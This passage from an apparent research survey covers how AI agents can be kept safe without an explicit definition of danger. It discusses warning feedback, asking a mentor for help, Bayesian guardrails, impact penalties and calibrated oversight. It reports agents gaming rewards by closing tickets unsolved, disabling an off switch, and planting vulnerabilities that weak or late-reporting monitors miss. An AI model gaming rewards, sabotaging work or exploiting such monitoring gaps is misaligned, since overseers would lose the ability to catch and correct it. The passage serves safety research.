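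Gallego also wrote five office scenarios with similar traps. In one, an agent earned three points for closing a support ticket without solving the problem and one point for solving it. With fixed instructions, the agent closed all ten tickets without solving the problems, earning a visible score of 30 and a hidden score of −10, but with EPO-Safe it solved all ten. By the last round, agents using EPO-Safe triggered no warnings in any of the five scenarios, with either Claude or Gemini 3 Flash.

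These are good results for so little feedback, but the environments are simple, and both models had probably already learned a lot about such hazards. The warnings were also immediate and, in the main experiments, always correct.

### False alarms and missed dangers

In a further test, harmless steps in the gridworlds could set off false warnings. When half of them did, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average. Gallego concludes that comparing several attempts filters out much of the noise.

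The average makes the method look more robust than it was. In Side Effects, the score fell from 43 to 35, the score for pushing the box into the corner. In Absent Supervisor, it fell from 41 to 17, the score for crossing the forbidden tile. The agent in Boat Race was already safe without warnings, and in Whisky and Gold the visible reward was enough to teach it. The agent needed the warnings in the other three gridworlds, and of those it kept its score only in Off Switch.

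Gallego suspects that missed dangers are worse than false alarms, but he did not test the effect of missed dangers. The closest case is the agent that was always told "No safety warnings", as if its supervisor missed every danger. In Boat Race, it started out safe but was going the wrong way round within two rounds of rewriting its rules. In Whisky and Gold, where the dangerous item also ruined its reward, it learned to avoid the trap. The effect of missing only some of the dangers, such as a tenth or a half, remains unknown.

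How well an agent can learn danger from feedback probably depends largely on whether the supervisor's misses are random. Suppose the agent takes the same action in nine attempts. If half of all harmless steps set off false alarms, a harmless action has a 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, chance of drawing a warning every time, so the agent can usually tell it from a real danger. A supervisor who misses half of all dangers at random has the same 0.2% chance of missing a dangerous action in all nine attempts. But a supervisor who cannot recognise the danger will miss it every time, and further attempts will only make the action look safer.

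### Is it easier to flag danger than to define it?

Gallego argues that flagging dangerous actions is easier than writing rules against them, because a reviewer only has to say whether an action was dangerous, without explaining why or what the agent should have done instead. This is a reply to the objection that someone who knows enough to send the warnings could perhaps just write the rules.

People can plausibly teach a system what is dangerous through their behaviour and feedback when they can recognise the harm, as with the metal bowl in the microwave. The people who trained the Blocker could stop a fatal move when they saw it, but they would have found it hard to write a program that recognised every way to die in Road Runner. Gallego's experiments do not show whether human feedback can supply a definition of danger, because a program generated the warnings from the hidden score, which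 already defined the danger exactly.

A reviewer who can easily flag one action may still struggle to flag thousands, because each one requires attention. Anthropic's testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through, although they could presumably have ruled out most of them in advance with a sentence or two.

The opposite of the claim is true for the bank's encryption keys. The reviewers could easily write a rule that no outsider may be able to predict the keys, but they cannot tell by looking at this particular program that it breaks the rule. That judgement is the one bit that EPO-Safe needs from them.

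## Can an agent avoid catastrophe through caution or by asking for help?

An agent can be careful without knowing which actions are dangerous. When it recognizes an unfamiliar situation, it can ask a person what to do. It can also keep several theories of how its surroundings work and act as though one of the more alarming ones were true. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches without giving the agent a list of dangers. However, the first approach depends on the quality of the person's answers, and the second works only if the agent has considered a theory close to the truth.

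### Small risks over a long run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair. At each step, their agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided one so far. Its chance of surviving a run of T steps is the product

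μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If every step is 99.9% safe, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, each step has to be about 99.999% safe.

Plaut and colleagues define *regret* as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step shrink towards zero, so a learner can keep making mistakes as long as they become rarer. That standard is too weak when a mistake can be catastrophic. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of only 0.1%, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of survival is about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, asking the mentor for help on a smaller and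 smaller share of steps.

The agent never observes μₜ, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

| μₜ(x, mentor's action in x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action in x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

This means that if the agent follows advice from a similar situation x′, its safety changes only a little. The constant L sets how quickly old advice becomes unreliable as situations become less similar. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably still good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent's measure of similarity would have to place the two spots far apart.

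### Why some agents can never stop asking

Even with this assumption, an agent in general has to keep asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if it asks on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor certainly would.

The proof places all situations on a line and divides it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, especially near the middle. An answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and L is 1. A wrong choice then carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 at worst and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it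 a 0.001% chance of survival.

In this example, the mentor's policy is a long list of unrelated answers that grows with the length of the run. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible mentor, but it does not show that catastrophe is inevitable if an agent with an ordinary human mentor stops asking for help.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

Plaut and colleagues use a two-part algorithm to prove that an agent's regret and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero if the mentor's policy follows a pattern simple enough to learn.

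The agent relies partly on a standard learning method called Hedge, keeping a weight for each candidate policy the mentor might be following. At random moments, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently from the mentor. At other times, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and considers the action that candidate recommends.

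The other part deals with unfamiliar situations. Before acting, the agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action, and it asks for help if it finds none. Hedge limits how often the agent makes mistakes, and this check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

The agent must know in advance a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must not be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor brakes whenever the gap to the next car is below some fixed distance, but doesn't know the distance. The class then contains one policy for each possible distance, and its VC dimension is 1. For a single gap, some policies brake and others don't, but no policy brakes at 30 metres and not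 at 20.

A low VC dimension is enough if situations arise partly by chance. An opponent who could choose each gap exactly might keep picking gaps close to the unknown braking distance, where the agent is most likely to be wrong. For that case, the proof needs the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that the braking rule does not satisfy.

### Actions that cannot be undone

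An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be very useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward. Some of its actions are irreversible, nobody resets it after a mistake, and it may never see the same state twice.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which, and it gets one attempt.

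Here regret is the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting point, minus the reward the agent earns. Some earlier researchers compared the agent only with what was still possible from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell has zero regret, because no action can improve its situation. The new measure includes the reward it lost by going there.

The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues modify it to learn only when it asks for help, then add the check for unfamiliar situations. The resulting algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. Because the algorithm never uses μₜ, this guarantee holds for every way of assigning risks to actions that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose risks that represent the chance of moving into particular states, to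 show that the agent tends to end up in much the same states as the mentor. If R is the bound on the agent's total regret from catastrophes, its shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1) × R. Since R goes to zero, so does the average shortfall per step.

Nobody has to define danger for this agent, because it relies on the mentor's choices instead. But its need for help can fall extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is about 3% when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. When n is 10, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the bound down to 1%. A real agent might need to ask less often than these bounds allow, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving it initial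 data would help.

They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Such a measure is hard to get. For example, the filters that failed on Cao and Bansal's slippery road had no warning that the situation was unfamiliar.

### When the mentor does not know the answer

The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving a run, an agent with no regret also has a 37% chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

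In this model, the mentor always gives an answer, never "I don't know". Suppose the agent writes the bank's key-generating program, finds the program unfamiliar, and asks a reviewer whether to install it. The reviewer sees nothing wrong and says yes. The agent has no regret because it did what its mentor would do, but outsiders can still predict the keys. Local generalization then lets the agent install similar programs without asking, which spreads the error.

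Even if the mentor could admit ignorance, the agent would still need a safe fallback action, and a surgical robot halfway through an operation may not have one.

The mentor's policy also has to stay the same throughout the run, but Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a single session. An agent that asked for help on 3% of a million steps would send its mentor 30,000 questions.

The mentor does not always have to be as skilled as the agent. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually earn the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof also assumes a limited number of states and of theories about the environment. Under these conditions, an agent can surpass its mentor at the task, but it still relies on the mentor to be right about safety.

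### Assuming the worst plausible world

An agent that is itself cautious can rely on its mentor less often. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. Designers can make it more pessimistic by having it consider more models.

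Under an assumption about the available models, Cohen proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause "unprecedented events". The designers do not need to specify which events worry them or have a baseline from which to penalise departures. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent may defer to a mentor. Over time, it comes to perform at least about as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

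Novelty is an imperfect sign of harm, though. A safer way to make a drug could be entirely new. And if the bank had already used predictable keys for years without noticing, another set would still be harmful but not unprecedented.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism in a safety filter, or guardrail, outside the agent. The guardrail keeps many hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis has a weight, called the *prior* before any observations and the *posterior* afterwards. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observations, so hypotheses that predicted the data well gain weight.

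Suppose an agent in a laboratory wants to heat a new compound, and the guardrail has three hypotheses about it.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of an explosion | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Heat-sensitive | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Highly unstable | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The last column adds up to 0.0279, so the average risk is about 2.8%. A filter that used this average with a 5% limit would let the agent heat the compound. The cautious rule instead uses the risk estimate from the hypothesis with the largest number in the last column. Here that hypothesis is "heat-sensitive", which gives a risk of 20%, so the filter blocks the action.

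Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true risk when the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. As data accumulate, the true hypothesis comes to have the most weight. Any other hypothesis that then has a higher value in the last column must predict more harm, to make up for its lower weight.

The bound can fail when data are scarce. If the compound is highly unstable, the true risk is 90%, not the guardrail's estimate of 20%. Further evidence could correct this fairly quickly. If it doubled the weight of "highly unstable" relative to "heat-sensitive", their products would be equal, and any further increase would raise the estimate to 90%. But the designers cannot use the theorem to determine when they have enough data, and the agent may try to heat the compound before then.

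### How much caution the guarantee requires

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule. They rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk predicted by any kept hypothesis.

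In the laboratory example, the guardrail's risk estimate changes with α even though the evidence stays the same. With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps only "stable" and estimates the risk at 0.1%. With α at 0.05, it also keeps "heat-sensitive", and the estimate rises to 20%. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three, and the estimate rises to 90%.

The guarantee comes with a condition on α. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. The bound holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ if

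α < δ × prior weight of the true hypothesis.

This works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This bound holds from the first observation, unlike the bound for independent data.

The guardrail has to be more conservative when the true hypothesis has a lower prior weight. If the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005 for a prior weight of 1%, and below 0.00000005 for a prior weight of one in a million. With α that low, the guardrail may have to take many alarming but unlikely hypotheses seriously. Because the designers don't know which hypothesis is true, they have to assume a minimum for its prior weight.

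If the true hypothesis is missing, its prior weight is zero and no value of α will work. More data will shift weight toward the hypotheses that best predict the observations, but these may be badly wrong about a rare harm.

The data must also contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues do not require anyone to write a safety rule, but they do require a process that produces this information, and they leave its design to future work. One of their examples shows why the design matters. It compares two hypotheses, "the record shows harm when harm has occurred" and "the record shows whatever someone enters". While the records are accurate, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Once the records start to be wrong, the evidence favours the second, and the guardrail gives less weight to the hypothesis that tracks real harm.

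If α is small enough, both hypotheses remain under consideration until the first false record. If the hypothesis that tracks real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This does not help when the records were wrong from the start, as they were when the reviewers approved the predictable keys.

Finally, computing the posterior exactly is usually impossible for a realistic set of hypotheses, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate it with neural networks. One open problem they list is how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the resulting risk estimates.

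### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, each with ten yes-or-no features. The agent can see the features but has to learn which ones affect the average payout, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hypotheses. If a single payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games with each setting.

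They compared the cautious rules with a guardrail that used the average risk and with one that was given the true hypothesis. The guardrail with the true hypothesis prevented nearly all explosions when the limit on risk per turn was strict enough. With a limit of 10%, the agent often died even under this guardrail. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 turns would have a 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, chance of dying.

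The results for the rule with α depended heavily on the value of α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but collected little reward. The rule designed for independent data was similarly conservative. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the one that used the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

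The cautious rules therefore showed no clear advantage over the average, even though the environment suited them because the true hypothesis was always on the list, the definition of harm was exact, and stopping the game was a safe fallback. With equal prior weights on 1,024 hypotheses, a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, and at such values the guardrail blocks nearly everything. For levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

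### LawZero's guardrail

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal. It is building Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without having goals. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models. LawZero says the guardrail would examine another system's actions, responses and history, and block what it predicts would cause harm. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

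*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design, which separates what people say from what is true. If a report states that a program is safe, the training data record only that the report contains this claim. The Predictor, the part of the system that estimates probabilities, must separately estimate how likely the program is to be safe.

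This could help with harms that reviewers fail to recognise. Unlike a filter trained on the bank reviewers' labels, the Predictor could treat their approval of the key-generating program as weak evidence and still infer, from what it had learned about cryptography, that an outsider could probably predict the keys. Whether it would is unknown. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting claims from facts must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards.

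The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it:

Δ = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the output. Because the rule uses log-odds, the same increase in probability can produce very different values of Δ. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a Δ of about 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% gives 0.04. The guardrail could therefore release an output that adds a percentage point of risk to an already dangerous situation. The guardrail also uses the Predictor's averaged probability and doesn't search for a cautious hypothesis, so the margin for error has to come from the threshold.

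Bengio and colleagues also ask whether training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system never answered. Their theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound, R times C, would be one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the safety case depends on arguments that both are small.

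The argument for C is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so nothing steers it towards the dangerous cases. The argument for R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. If the guardrail had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each turn, the chance of it approving all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and independence is doubtful because a single false belief about what harms vulnerable people could cause most of the errors at once. If that belief came from gaps in the data, the theorem would not cover the resulting harm, because it measures danger by the probabilities the data support, not the true ones.

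The guardrail can also approve many outputs that are individually acceptable but cause harm together. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series stays within the limit, and they say designers must check this assumption for each use. They also assume withholding an answer is safe. For an agent, somebody would have to supply a cautious default action.

People still have to name the harmful event, though they can do so in ordinary language, and the Predictor can allow for several interpretations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that an imperfect definition is enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of it. But an agent behind the guardrail will search for actions that pass, and it may find some that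 do serious damage without counting as the named event.

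## Can a filter limit an agent's impact instead of listing dangers?

LawZero's guardrail still needs people to name the harmful event. Impact measures are meant to avoid this by penalising an agent for any change to its surroundings that its task does not require. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room would not think to list every vase and cable in the way, but a robot that left everything except the box as it was would probably not damage any of them.

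### Change compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the current state is from a baseline, and β is the weight given to that distance. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette because it cannot get the reward otherwise.

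A poor baseline can cause bad behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anyone else from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step.

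The measure of distance matters too. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages over every state s that the world could be in:

d = average over s of max( R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0 ).

R(x, s) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

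### Keeping other goals within reach

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn on that goal if it took action a in state s. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) | / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

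where R is the reward for its real task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could earn 10 on each if it did nothing. If it breaks a machine, it could earn only 4 on one and 9 on the other. The penalty is 7/20, or 0.35, and with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.23 of its reward for that step.

The extra goals can be random. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers really wanted. In small gridworlds, five random goals were enough. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A version that planned several steps ahead passed all five of the team's tests, including one with an off switch. A version that compared only the next step disabled the switch, because the shutdown would have come after that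 step.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) tested the method in a game with billions of possible states, using a single extra goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. On four tasks, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty, and it earned less reward on only one task. When the penalty weight λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

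In principle, this method could catch a harm that no person recognises. If the agent that wrote the bank's key-generating program knew the secret number, it could read the bank's messages, which would help it with many goals. The penalty would therefore be large even though the reviewers saw nothing wrong. But setting the penalty would require accurate estimates of what the agent could do with the number. And if only an outsider knew the number, the agent's own abilities might hardly change, so the penalty could be small. An agent could avoid the penalty in the same way by building a second agent and letting that one gather power.

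### Large changes that do no harm

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an agent in a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that releases a little poisonous gas over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't fix this, because the penalty per kilogram is the same for both gases. Designers could add goals that reflect the difference, but they would then again have to specify what is harmful.

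The size of an agent's impact is also a poor guide to danger in chaotic environments. Almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that predicts far enough ahead would find that almost everything it does has an enormous impact. Better prediction makes this problem worse, which is a drawback in a method meant to restrain very capable agents.

Narrower versions have helped with current language-model agents. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which reduced over-correction by about 72%. The gate requires a list of actions that are hard to undo, but not a definition of which deletions are harmful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one team that could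 harm another, absent team. A penalty cut the share of risky favours that led to harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty applied only to favours that did harm, so someone had to define the harm first.

Designers also have to choose λ, the weight on the impact penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that a single reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

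### Overseers and an adjustable penalty

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let experience set λ. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, also replaces the extra goals with *overseers*, which can be weaker AI models or any other rule that gives an action a score. The agent proposes several actions and rates the usefulness U of each. One of the proposals is always a fallback action a₀. The penalty is the total distance between the overseers' scores qᵢ for an action and their scores for the fallback:

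Δ(a) = Σ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀) |.

The system picks the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a).

Suppose an action has a usefulness of 10 and the fallback has 2. Two overseers give the action safety scores of 6 and 8, and the fallback 7 and 9, so the penalty is 2. With λ at 3, the action is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and beats the fallback. The agent takes the fallback once λ reaches 4, where both are worth 2 and ties go to the fallback. The penalty would also be 2 if the overseers had given the action 8 and 10, because the formula penalizes improvements on the fallback as much as deteriorations.

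After each step, the system learns whether the action did harm and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

The loss ℓ ranges from 0 for a safe step to 1 for a violation. The target α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With a 5% target, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and a safe step lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe steps offset one violation.

This rule comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*. Cao and Bansal's filter used a similar rule to adjust its allowance for prediction errors, whereas this one adjusts the decisions themselves. Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps

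average loss ≤ α + ( (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_safe is the value at which the agent always takes the fallback. The proof makes no assumption about how the surroundings behave, and it holds even if an adversary picks the situations. Nobody has to supply transition probabilities or show that tomorrow will resemble the calibration data. That is a real advantage over the shields and learned filters.

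### What a 5% target permits

Suppose the agent in the example faces the same choice at every step, the useful action is always harmful, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. Each violation raises λ by 0.095, so the agent does harm 43 times in a row before λ passes 4. It then takes the fallback, but each safe step lowers λ a little, and soon the agent tries the harmful action again. From then on, it does harm once every 20 steps. All of this is within the bound, which is 46% after 100 steps, 9.1% after 1,000 and 5.4% after 10,000.

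A larger η shortens the first run of violations. With η at 5, the agent switches after one violation, but that violation still happens. Designers could prevent it by starting λ high enough to rule out every harmful action and setting α to zero so that λ never falls. To do this, they would need to know how strongly the overseers would react to harms that nobody has seen yet.

The method therefore controls an average and cannot guarantee that a single catastrophe never happens. In a test by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot had to cross a crowded area, simulated from video of real pedestrians, while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. At the slowest of four adjustment speeds, it met the target with an average of 3.3 metres but still hit someone. It avoided collisions at the three faster adjustment speeds. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method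 is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for those.

Even if a filter grades violations by severity, harmless steps can still offset a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale with two reference points. The first is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent. The second, usually far worse, is how well they would go if events had no connection to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls just below the first point, while a catastrophe takes the world much of the way to the second. A designer could give the vase a loss of 0.001 and the catastrophe a loss of 1, the maximum. With a target of 5% average loss, 19 harmless steps would still offset the catastrophe. The scale also depends on people's true preferences, so it is more useful for analysing agents than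 for running a filter.

### Results in games and software

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games full of moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each with one concern, such as honesty or preventing harm. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
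|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets, and the small overshoot at 5% is well within the bound for such short runs. The agent lost no reward at the 15% target in the first game, but in the second it lost about a fifth even at the loosest target.

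In a test on 300 real software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, researchers told the agent to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough solution about half the time. A 5% target cut the share of sabotaged solutions from 55.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut the share of tasks solved from 29.0% to 14.3%.

The overseers may have contributed little to that result. The fallback, a quick minimal attempt, solved 12.0% of the tasks and was never sabotaged. If a designer with no overseers used the thorough solution on a random 9% of tasks and the fallback on the rest, we would expect 5.0% to be sabotaged and about 13.5% to be solved, which differs from the result with overseers by two or three tasks out of 300. The designer would have to know the sabotage rate beforehand, whereas Overman and Bayati's method finds the right level of caution by itself, though mainly from reports of actual violations.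 When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 models and a 5% target, sabotage was 7.1% with a single overseer and 4.7% with ten.

Overseers that gave arbitrary scores could also satisfy the theorem, because it requires only that every action other than the fallback has some penalty. The guarantee comes from the fallback and the reports, but good overseers let the agent do more useful work at a given violation rate.

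### When the fallback is not safe

The proof assumes that the fallback never causes a loss. This was true by definition in the MACHIAVELLI games. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.5 counted the ethical violations in each option. The option with the fewest was the fallback, and only violations beyond that number were treated as a loss. In the software tasks, Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the fallback. All four kept sabotage within about one percentage point of a 10% target, but two of the three proposed solutions were always free of sabotage.

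Doing nothing is a poor fallback for a car on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the default outcome is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An adjustable λ makes this worse, because the system would raise λ after each crash and push the agent harder towards the action that caused it. In the pedestrian experiment, a competing method sometimes made the robot stand still when it could find no safe path, and pedestrians ran into it.

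### How far overseers can be wrong

Overman and Bayati prove a lemma that limits how much overseers' scoring errors can change the penalty. Suppose each overseer i's scores are always within σᵢ of those an ideal version of it would give, and let σ be the sum of these bounds over all the overseers. Then the penalty is always within 2σ of its ideal value. The factor of 2 arises because each overseer scores both the action and the fallback. If it scores one too high and the other too low, the gap between them can change by up to 2σᵢ.

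In the earlier example, the ideal penalty was 2 and the agent switched to the fallback at a λ of 4. If each of the two overseers can be wrong by 0.25, σ is 0.5 and the penalty can be from 1 to 3, so the agent switches at a λ between about 2.7 and 8. If each can be wrong by 0.5, the penalty can fall to zero, in which case no λ will make the agent switch.

The general result is

λ needed to exclude all harm ≤ B / (κ − 2σ).

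B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the fallback, and κ is the smallest penalty that ideal overseers would give any harmful action. The result holds only if κ > 2σ. Small errors therefore make the system more conservative, but errors half as large as the penalty can cancel it.

For the bank's encryption keys, there may be no warning to cancel. Suppose the fallback is an older program that generates sound keys. Overseers that cannot detect the flaw in the new program have no reason to score it differently from the old one, and more overseers with the same blind spot would not increase the penalty. Better overseers might help, perhaps models that debate each other in front of a judge. In practice, the scores would probably differ slightly because of something like the program's length. A large enough λ would make even that small difference a reason to keep the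 old program, but λ rises only when somebody reports a violation.

### When nobody reports the violation

The system treats an unreported violation as a safe step and lowers λ. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reports average out over time if they are as likely to exaggerate the loss as to understate it. Missed violations always understate the loss, so they do not average out. If the supervisor reports a share r of violations and raises no false alarms, the rule holds the *reported* rate at α, and the true violation rate can be as high as α/r. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a supervisor noticed violations at that rate, a 5% target would allow a true rate of about 37%.

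Late reports also weaken the guarantee. If every violation is reported within D steps, the bound grows by D/n. For an agent that makes one decision a minute, D is about a million if a theft takes two years to be reported. The bound would then exceed 100%, and so be uninformative, for the first two years of operation.

In the software experiment, the researchers knew which solutions contained a vulnerability because they had asked for it. The bank has no record of which programs are vulnerable. Each time its reviewers approve another program with predictable keys, the system counts the step as safe, lowers λ and gives the agent slightly more freedom.

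## Can formal proof replace human judgement of what is safe?

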